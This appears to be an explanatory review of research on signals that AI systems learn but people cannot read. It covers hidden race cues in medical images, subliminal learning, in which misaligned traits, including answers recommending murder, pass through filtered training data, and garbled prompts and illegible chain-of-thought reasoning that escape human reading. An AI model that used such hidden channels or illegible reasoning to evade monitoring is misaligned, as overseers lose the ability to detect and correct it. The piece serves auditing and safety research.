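| Information used to predict race | AUC without the image | AUC with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | above 0.95 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most | above 0.95 |
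| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most | above 0.95 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Average bone density also differs between groups, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up. The classifiers still scored about 0.95 for Black patients, though some bone may have remained visible. But the score fell to 0.75 when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases. Disease may matter more than the labels suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few training images.

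They then damaged the images to find out where the signal was. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail and keeping the broad light and dark areas, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail. Classifiers trained on low-pass images did well until the blur was severe, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

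So no region and no level of detail was essential. Many weak hints spread across the image would produce this result, just as 10,000 nearly useless numbers can add up to a reliable answer, and a search for any single sign would miss them. The team acknowledged that a combination of features could be partly responsible, but could not say which.

### The machine and its settings

If the signal is everywhere in the image, it may come from how hospitals make the image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed all the anatomy by counting the pixels of each shade of grey and discarding their positions. Using only these counts, the best model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. Part of the difference is easy to describe. On average, Black patients' images had more pixels in a band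 of dark greys and fewer in a band of light ones. Body build can also affect these counts, so they do not isolate the effect of the X-ray machine.

The same researchers also used full images from a single model of X-ray machine, with the tube voltage fixed and the exposure kept within a narrow range. The AUC was 0.99, the same as without these controls. A classifier therefore does not need differences in those settings to identify race from a full image, though it may use them when they are available.

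Other technical differences may matter more. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite a 2024 paper by William Lotter as showing that recording parameters, such as the view from which the X-ray is taken, contribute heavily to race recognition. Lotter also reported that correcting for such factors reduces underdiagnosis, in which a model wrongly labels a sick patient healthy.

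Sutariya and Petersen built on that result, using only frontal views. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and measured how well a new classifier could predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.639 on patients from the training hospital and 0.623 on patients from another. These figures are far below 0.98 partly because the network had learned to recognise disease, not race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.593, removing about a quarter of the advantage over guessing, but did not lower it at the training hospital. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.566, but made diagnosis there noticeably worse.

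In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the cue in words. In their system, a language model proposes differences between small samples of two groups of X-rays, and another model ranks the proposals by how well they fit the full groups. They applied the system to images that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. The proposals for the White group included the position of implanted catheters and breathing tubes, while seven of the top ten for the Asian group described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors.

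This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The proposals describe what the two groups of images have in common, but nobody checked whether removing a catheter changes the classifier's answer. Catheters also cannot explain how a classifier can still identify race from an image that no longer looks like an X-ray. And on test cases where the true difference was known, the system's first proposal was right only 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest cases.

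### From signal to diagnosis

By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, MIT reported. If such a device relied on race, a radiologist checking its work might never notice. Suppose a model misses 10% of pneumonias in White patients and 20% in Black patients. A radiologist reviewing one of the missed cases would see pneumonia on the X-ray and "healthy" in the model's output, but nothing connecting the mistake to race. Highlighting the part of the image that most influenced the model would not help much, because nearly every part contains information about race. But anyone with the patients' records could quickly find the problem by sorting the errors by race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend this kind of audit, which works even if nobody identifies the cue the model uses.

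Some diagnostic AI systems make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* drew attention to this problem in 2021, and *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review, found differences in several tools. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. CheXzero detected three conditions at least as well as the radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did.

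It is much less clear that the race signal causes these gaps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on six models. They found the part of each activation that could predict race through a weighted sum, subtracted it, and retrained a simple diagnostic classifier on the rest. If the diagnoses had relied on that part, they should have become less accurate.

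Removing the signal for race lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015, even though race had been readable with an average AUC of 0.83. The gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups also barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing the signal for heart failure, which was harder to read, lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018. Kim and colleagues suggest that the racial gap instead reflects differences in how common the conditions are in each group and how they look on an X-ray.

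However, the subtraction didn't remove all the information about race. A more flexible network could still predict race from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model might be able to use what remained. The experiment also kept the underlying models frozen, whereas hospitals often use models that have been trained further. The X-ray research gives strong evidence that networks pick up an imperceptible cue from unaltered images, but only weak evidence that this cue causes wrong diagnoses.

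### Signatures on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories use different stains and scanners. A network can learn these differences along with the signs of disease. Suppose 80% of hospital A's training slides are cancerous but only 20% of hospital B's. A network that recognised only the hospital would be right 80% of the time. If hospital B then bought hospital A's scanner and stains, the network might label all of B's slides cancerous and be wrong about 80% of them.

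*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested seven pathology foundation models, which are large networks that developers reuse for many tasks. Using the models' activations, the researchers could identify which slide a piece of prostate tissue came from 81% to 90% of the time. Accuracy stayed high after they converted the images to greyscale, so stain colour cannot be the only feature that identifies a slide. They attribute the rest to texture, structural patterns and traces of image compression. Some of these differences may be harmless, since slides from different patients also contain different tissue.

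The models did well on tissue from slides they had already seen, but even the best one classified tissue from new slides correctly only 59.7% of the time. That model also had the strongest slide signatures, so a strong signature does not by itself predict poor performance on new slides.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) links hospital signatures to particular errors that occur without an attacker. When a network's activations for a slide resemble those for slides from the same hospital with a different diagnosis, the resemblance biases the prediction towards the wrong diagnosis. The size of this effect varied widely across ten models. As *HERO* (2026) points out, any diagnostic tool built on such a model inherits the weakness. A change of scanner or staining method can then alter the tool's predictions.

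### Texture and shape

People can overlook a cue that they can see. Geirhos et al. (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which an object's shape suggested one class and its surface another. People mostly classify such pictures by shape. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur, and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

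Many researchers had assumed that these networks also recognised objects by shape. The mistake was easy to make with ordinary photographs, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, and either cue gives the right answer. Which cue the network uses matters when the surface changes, as in a drawing. The same researchers retrained the network on photographs repainted in various artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide to the class. The network then relied more on shape and became more accurate and more robust.

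*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with better ImageNet scores generally had a weaker preference for texture, although switching to an attention-based design made no substantial difference. Vision models have improved a lot since then, so the elephant-skinned cat isn't a reliable guide to how current ones behave.

Some surface patterns fool classifiers without resembling anything. In 2017 a group at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles, and a group at Google printed a sticker that made a classifier label a banana a toaster. People can see both patterns but would not connect them with rifles or toasters the way the classifiers did. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often such failures happen by accident, but they do show that a cue of this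 kind can survive printing, changes of angle and a camera. Similarly, Gichoya and colleagues found that their race classifiers did worse on a set of re-digitised X-rays, but still better than chance.

### Which of these cues have names?

The reliance on texture now has a name, and an overseer who knows about it can look at the elephant-skinned cat and predict the mistake. Race recognition from heart ultrasound also has a fairly ordinary explanation. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found in 2022 that race was harder to predict from these videos than age or sex, and that the predictions transferred poorly to another hospital. Its experiments suggest that the models relied on known characteristics that differ between racial groups.

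For other kinds of scan, researchers know roughly where the cue is but not what it is. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that classifiers mostly used areas outside the heart, and cropping tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. In brain MRI, the signal seems to be mainly anatomical. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated each scan into a version that preserved the anatomy and a summary of the contrast produced by the scanner and its settings. Classifiers predicted race with 93% accuracy from the anatomy and 68% from the contrast, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy from the contrast often fell to chance on scans from other collections. But "anatomy" is too broad a description to help anyone predict a particular error.

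The signatures on tissue slides are also only partly explained. Converting the slides to greyscale shows that colour is not the full explanation. An engineer could investigate "texture and compression artefacts", but a pathologist could not use that phrase to tell which slides a model will get wrong.

Chest X-rays remain the hardest case to explain. Shades of grey, the view and the area around the lungs each explain part of the networks' performance, and positioning or later image processing may explain more. Nobody has yet described what allows a network to reach 0.99 on images taken by one model of machine at nearly constant settings.

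## Can training data carry a defect that no reader would notice?

The chest X-ray classifiers picked up an unexplained cue from the images they were classifying. A defect can also enter a model earlier, through its training data, and then appear on ordinary inputs. Developers often train language models on text that other models wrote. They first filter this text to remove mistakes and offensive content, but the filter can only catch problems that are visible in the text.

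*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) showed that a harmful trait can pass through such a filter. It is the fullest account of subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated outputs.

### Owls in the numbers

The main experiment uses two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 nano. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of every conversation) saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers then ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. They throw out every reply that breaks the required format, between 23% and 38% of the total, and keep 10,000 of the rest.

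The other copy, the student, never sees the system prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the number lists, which means they continue its training on this small set of examples. They then ask it for its favourite animal, using 50 wordings of the question. The student names the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals and trees, ten traits in all, and every student moved towards its teacher's choice. Students did not shift in this way if their numbers came from a teacher with no system prompt, or from one with a different favourite. The cause must therefore be in the particular numbers that an owl-favouring teacher writes. The effect was weaker when the researchers asked for stories or set multiple-choice questions, and a few students then showed no shift.

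A preference for owls is harmless, so the team also tested a teacher with a harmful trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security holes, which earlier work had shown to cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher also wrote number lists, and the researchers removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. They then trained a student on the remaining lists and asked it neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Almost 10% of its answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with human values. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and below 1% for students of two teachers that were not misaligned.

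In a more realistic version, the same teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and another model rated as harmless. The misaligned teacher's student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of its answers recommended murder. The paper prints ten solutions that only just passed the filter, and they are ordinary arithmetic about warehouse patrols and shark sightings, apart from some untidy formatting and an odd remark about bakeries.

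### Looking for the signal

Cloud and colleagues looked for references to the traits that their filters might have missed. They read the most frequent number outputs and found none. They asked a language model to identify the trait from the data, and it did no better than chance. They also put the number lists, up to the entire dataset, into the prompt of a GPT-4.1 nano that had not been trained on them, then asked for its favourite animal. Its answers did not shift, although they do when the model is trained on the same numbers.

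Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, so their order matters. The transfer also depends on which model trains on them. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did not pick up a preference from numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, and transfer failed between most pairs of different OpenAI models too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. If the lists contained a coded reference to owls that any capable model could work out, Qwen should have learned the preference.

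These checks leave open the possibility that the signal can be described, and later work found a partial description. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then made artificial lists by drawing every number at random according to those counts, which removed any pattern in the order. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

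For the Pythia models, a table of number frequencies describes much of the signal exactly. A person could use the table to recognise the data, but nothing in it would suggest dogs or elephants, so they couldn't predict what a model would learn from the data.

### What shared starting weights guarantee

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the transfer. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step on some task, such as favouring owls. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs, it also improves at the teacher's task, unless the two weight changes are exactly at right angles.

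The main idea is easiest to see in a model with a single output. Let Δ be the direction in which the teacher's weights changed, ε the small size of the change, and g the list of rates at which the output on some input changes with each weight. The teacher's output on that input differs from the student's by about ε(g · Δ). Training moves the student's weights along g in proportion to this difference, so the student's change is a positive multiple of

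ε(g · Δ)g.

The dot product of the student's step with the teacher's direction Δ is a positive multiple of ε(g · Δ)². A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's.

For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two weights, both starting at 0, and output the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. The owl question is the input (1, 2), and a model's owl score is its output on that input. Training on the owl question moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.2) and raises its owl score from 0 to 0.5. On an unrelated input, (3, −1), the teacher now outputs 0.1. Training the student to output 0.1 there moves its weights to (0.03, −0.01), which raises its owl score to 0.01, although it has never trained on the owl question. If the student also learns to match the teacher on the input (1, 1), its weights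 must become (0.1, 0.2), and its owl score rises to 0.5, the same as the teacher's.

The theorem covers a single small training step on the teacher's complete outputs, but the language-model experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered replies. The theorem therefore makes the effect less surprising but doesn't predict its size. It also doesn't apply when the student and teacher start from different weights.

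The team tested the role of starting weights in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave it 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained one copy, the teacher, to recognise digits using only its ordinary outputs. A second copy, the student, started from the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's 50 extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise real digits with high accuracy. Students with different starting weights failed, but they recovered some of the effect if the researchers first trained them to match the extra outputs that the teacher had produced before it learned any digits.

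This exception is an important difference between the *Nature* paper and the 2025 preprint. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), the team's summary of the preprint, states that the effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model. The *Nature* paper widens this to "behaviourally matched" models, which could matter in practice because developers often train one model to imitate another. It also reports transfer in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which the summary does not mention. In that model, the target animal's rate rose by an average of 31% relative to its starting value.

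### How numbers could carry a preference

One proposed mechanism is superposition in a language model's last layer. This layer turns an activation of a few thousand numbers into a score for each of many thousands of tokens, so the tokens can't all have independent directions, and raising one token's score also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. Zur, Loftus and colleagues call such tokens entangled in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025). If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model told to love owls will write 087 slightly more often. A student model trained to write 087 more often will also become more likely to name owls.

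Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found support for this in a narrower case, where the trait was a preference for one digit. The overlap between output directions, measured before training, predicted fairly well how much of the preference would leak through each direction. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, report that the trait still came through when Simon Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data. The word "entangled" is also used in different senses. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four, from two tokens' probabilities rising together to an internal state that controls the answer, and notes that evidence for one does not establish the others.

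Schrodi's team instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next digit at most positions in a list, but different digits at a few. Only those few positions distinguish the teacher being copied from the other. Hiding them during training mostly removed the transfer. Each one is consistent with several traits, but only one trait fits a large set of them. This explains where the information is in the data, but not how a model turns it into a preference for owls.

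Blank and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They averaged a model's activations with and without the system prompt, then took the difference between the two averages to get a single direction. Adding such a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called steering, and the direction is called a steering vector. They found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in much the same direction as the teacher's steering vector.

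Removing the direction from the teacher while it was writing numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along the direction it had learned eliminated more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Adding that direction to an untrained model made it name the animal more often.

On this account, the direction for "loves owls" has effects related to owls, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the owl-related effects but not the changes to the numbers. Training moves the student's activations in the same direction because this helps it predict the numbers, and the student acquires the preference for owls as a result. This would explain why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to an untrained model did not make it name the animal,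 and students did not learn the preference from numbers either.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the link between owls and numbers has any meaning. A model that favours cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which suggests that accidental links play a large part.

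Hadley and Gultepe's other results fit less well with those of Blank and colleagues. The student's activations shifted along the steering vector that had given the teacher its trait, but showed no such shift when the trait came from a system prompt. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team compared the students with. Hadley and Gultepe used a direction taken from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself caused. A student could copy that shift without closely matching Hadley and Gultepe's direction. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector on the numbers from a prompted teacher.

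*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 colours and found that a preference for one colour tends to spill over to others in clusters, whereas one might expect random errors if the links are accidents. However, the clustering could arise entirely inside the student. If related colours have similar directions in its activations, a slightly inaccurate copy of one direction will strengthen its neighbours, even if the numbers mean nothing.

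### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, a cheap way to adjust a large model. Ordinary full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves W alone and adds a correction,

W + (α/r)BA,

where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the rank. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but at rank 8 the matrices B and A have only 64,000 between them. A low rank limits the correction to a few directions.

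In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on this shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at several ranks on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Preferences for other animals peaked at different ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning.

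The system prompt mattered just as much. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and Nief and colleagues varied this prompt in training and in testing. The table shows the share of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
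| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the training and test prompts differ, the result hardly depends on the training prompt, so the results are probably the model's usual rates under each test prompt. In tests with cats and eagles, the researchers applied the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt and recovered most of the effect. The student had in effect acquired an accidental backdoor triggered by its own name.

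Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. In a reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) accepts the curve but attributes it to the training settings. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, models trained at low ranks did pick up the trait. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples, models picked up the trait at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close as the data grew to a million examples.

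Variety mattered more than repetition. Forty passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800, as one would expect if the student needs many different divergence tokens. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word. Even so, full fine-tuning took up to a hundred times as many lists as Cloud and colleagues had used, so the choice of method can make a large practical difference.

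### Different models, and pictures

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues re-examined the role of shared starting weights. They trained many students under different settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% passed this test, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the largest was 61.1 points. When one model was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different design, 14% passed.

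All of these results were far above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary for transfer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee transfer but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The results also weaken the argument that the numbers carry meaning for only one model. But among the Pythia models, the gains without shared starting weights were usually tiny, and the largest often followed very long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

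The team also measured the effect at different points in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Transfer through numbers was weak in early snapshots of the Pythia models and rose sharply later. Some snapshots passed on a preference well but acquired one poorly, and others did the reverse. So a developer who finds no transfer from a model to its own copy can't assume that the model's outputs are safe for training a different model.

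In a second set of experiments, they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, using ordinary text that mentioned no animals. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is weaker evidence for an unreadable signal, because the probabilities include those of the animals' names. Leaving 43 such names out of the training sharply reduced the transfer, and an auditor could have looked for those names.

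In November, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that training a model on numbers also affects the pictures generated with it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on 100,000 number lists from teacher models with various preferences. They then used the resulting student model to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often with the student than with the original model. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly carried over.

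The studies disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Study | Models | Number lists | Weights adjusted | Transfer without shared starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 family, Qwen, Gemma | 10,000 | Undisclosed for OpenAI's models, low-rank for open ones | Only after matching, in digit classifiers |
| Nief and colleagues | Mainly Qwen and Gemma | 10,000 | Low-rank and full | Not tested |
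| Feng | Qwen | 10,000 to 1 million | Low-rank and full | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Small Pythia and OLMo models without chat training | About 10,000 | Low-rank and full | Yes, usually weak |
| Amjith and colleagues | Qwen with vision | 100,000 | Low-rank | Not tested |

The strongest and most regular results come from OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI's service fine-tunes them.

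### Reading the data or testing the student

In all these experiments the trait is easy to describe. For example, "it names owls when asked for its favourite animal" predicts the student's behaviour well. The signal in the data, however, has no usable description. An overseer who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers, but would probably notice the owls after asking the student for its favourite animal a few dozen times. Testing the student can therefore reveal a trait that reading the data would miss, but only under certain conditions.

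The tester has to think of the right question. For general misalignment this may not be hard, since neutral questions drew bad answers almost one time in ten. Narrower traits are harder to test for, and the student's trait may not match the teacher's. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. They had mostly picked up the topic without the hatred. Someone who knew about the teacher and tested for hostility to cats would have missed the change in two of the three students.

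The test also has to resemble the training. Cloud and colleagues added formatting instructions to their misalignment questions partly because this strengthened the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test without such a match can miss a trait entirely. The researchers passed an owl preference down a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers its predecessor generated. With the default system prompt, the first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth in 21.1%. With an empty prompt, the tenth students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question. The researchers could measure this shift only because they had the teachers, which someone looking for an unknown trait would not have.

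A tester who only counts answers can miss a trait even with the right prompt. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start of training, but the model almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps. The sampling method excluded unlikely words, so the rising probability had no visible effect until it crossed a threshold. A tester with access to the probabilities would have seen the trait much earlier.

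Amjith and colleagues could identify nearly every student's trait from the changes in its weights, without the training data. Cloud and colleagues recommend that developers also track where their models and data come from. The same list of numbers may be harmless to one model but change another, so an overseer needs to know which model generated it and which model will train on it.

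## Do language models read or write text that means something only to them?

The number lists in subliminal learning changed a model when it was trained on them but had no effect when placed in a prompt. Other strings that look like gibberish do affect a model when placed in a prompt, and some models write odd text of their own while working on a problem. An overseer who checks a language model by reading its inputs and outputs could miss a failure that depends on such text.

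Strange text could be noise, which does nothing for the model. It could be shorthand that other readers could learn. Or it could have private content, meaning information that the model can use but no other reader can recover. We can start to tell these apart by removing the text or giving it to another reader.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the text | Effect of giving it to another reader |
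|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers get no worse | No help |
| Shorthand | Answers get worse | Helps, perhaps after practice |
| Private content | Answers get worse | No help, even after practice |

### Garbled prompts that still work

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) that a computer search can turn many ordinary prompts into unreadable ones that produce similar answers, often in several different models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues tested how much of a passage's meaning such strings can carry. They shuffled the words of an ordinary passage and scattered exclamation marks among them. At each of many steps, a search then tried many single-token changes and kept the one that made two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, most likely to translate the string back into the original.

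One passage was about a girl called Carly, who collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The garbled version is full of scraps of computer code and stray words such as "algebra" and "dinner", but it also contains "seastar", "starfish", "arms" and all three numbers.

The researchers then asked models ordinary questions about the garbled passages. One set covered 100 invented facts about fictional companies and people, so a model could not answer from memory. Another consisted of 100 easy school mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

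| Passage given to the model | Invented facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

With the garbled passages, the models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics, so Mistral and Vicuna are not the only models that can use the strings. With only the shuffled words, they kept about 55% on the facts and 30% on the mathematics, so a good part of the result comes from ordinary words in the wrong order.

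Duan and colleagues' own analysis supports this. When they deleted tokens one at a time, deleting those from the original passage usually affected the model most. When they barred the search from using the original words, the strings worked much less well. They conclude that models filter out the noise and work out how the remaining words fit together, with help from the question that follows.

They also tried keeping only the most influential 70% of each original passage. Models then solved at most 25% of the mathematics problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the same models given the garbled passages. The garbled strings may therefore carry more than keywords, but the shortened passage in the printed example has lost the number 14, so nobody could solve that problem. They don't report testing how well people can answer questions about the garbled strings, and someone who saw Carly's string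 next to the question might work out a fair amount.

The team also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with good, readable answers. Another model then compared their responses with those of models trained on the original instructions. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, where 50% means equally good. The models probably learned much of what they needed from the readable answers. On a different test, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either version of the instructions, and 58.2% after training on the answers alone. The garbled instructions made more difference for the larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% with no instructions.

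Practice also helps models read garbled text, as we would expect if it were shorthand. After training on nearly 15,000 garbled mathematics examples, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the ordinary versions of those examples.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed 208 unreadable prompts of ten tokens each. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

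The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others, so the researchers' judgement was better than chance. But they could see the model's output when they marked the tokens. An overseer would need to predict what an unfamiliar string will do, which is harder than recognising afterwards why a string worked.

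### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this partly through reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model when its final answer is right, whether or not the steps are readable. If the steps stop making sense to people, an overseer who checks them for bad intentions or mistakes loses a valuable source of evidence.

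Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that, among 14 models, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then answered in clear prose. Claude models were more legible. Within a family of similarly trained models, the larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder. Cutting off the reasoning at a set level of illegibility lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the strange text.

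DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies run copies of it for customers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting Jose's copy had set it up badly. A faulty copy can produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks almost like tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The researcher re-ran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but used a different host. GPT-4o again scored the reasoning for illegibility.

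| | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1 improved most on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, getting 78% of them wrong on the original host and 48% on the new one. If the gibberish had been a superior private language, R1 should have done worse without it.

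Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. The grader had also given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing the effect in open models and warns about relying on language models as judges.

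Jose still defends the narrower claim that illegible reasoning could help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. An overseer would then be unable to follow something that affects the answer. The re-run does not rule this out, as nostalgebraist agreed, because it compared gibberish with clear reasoning rather than with no reasoning. Jose also thinks, though not confidently, that the results for Alibaba's Qwen models, which include QwQ, depend less on the host. For R1, noise from a faulty server is now the best explanation of the worst examples. The 53% drop is harder to interpret, because cutting the reasoning short also removes any readable steps that would have followed.

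### Shorthand and words that change their meaning

DeepSeek's later model V3.2 writes reasoning that looks like the start of a new language. On long puzzles it drops verbs, then the spaces between words, and occasionally uses a Chinese phrase. An obvious explanation is that DeepSeek's training penalises long reasoning, so the model has developed a compressed code.

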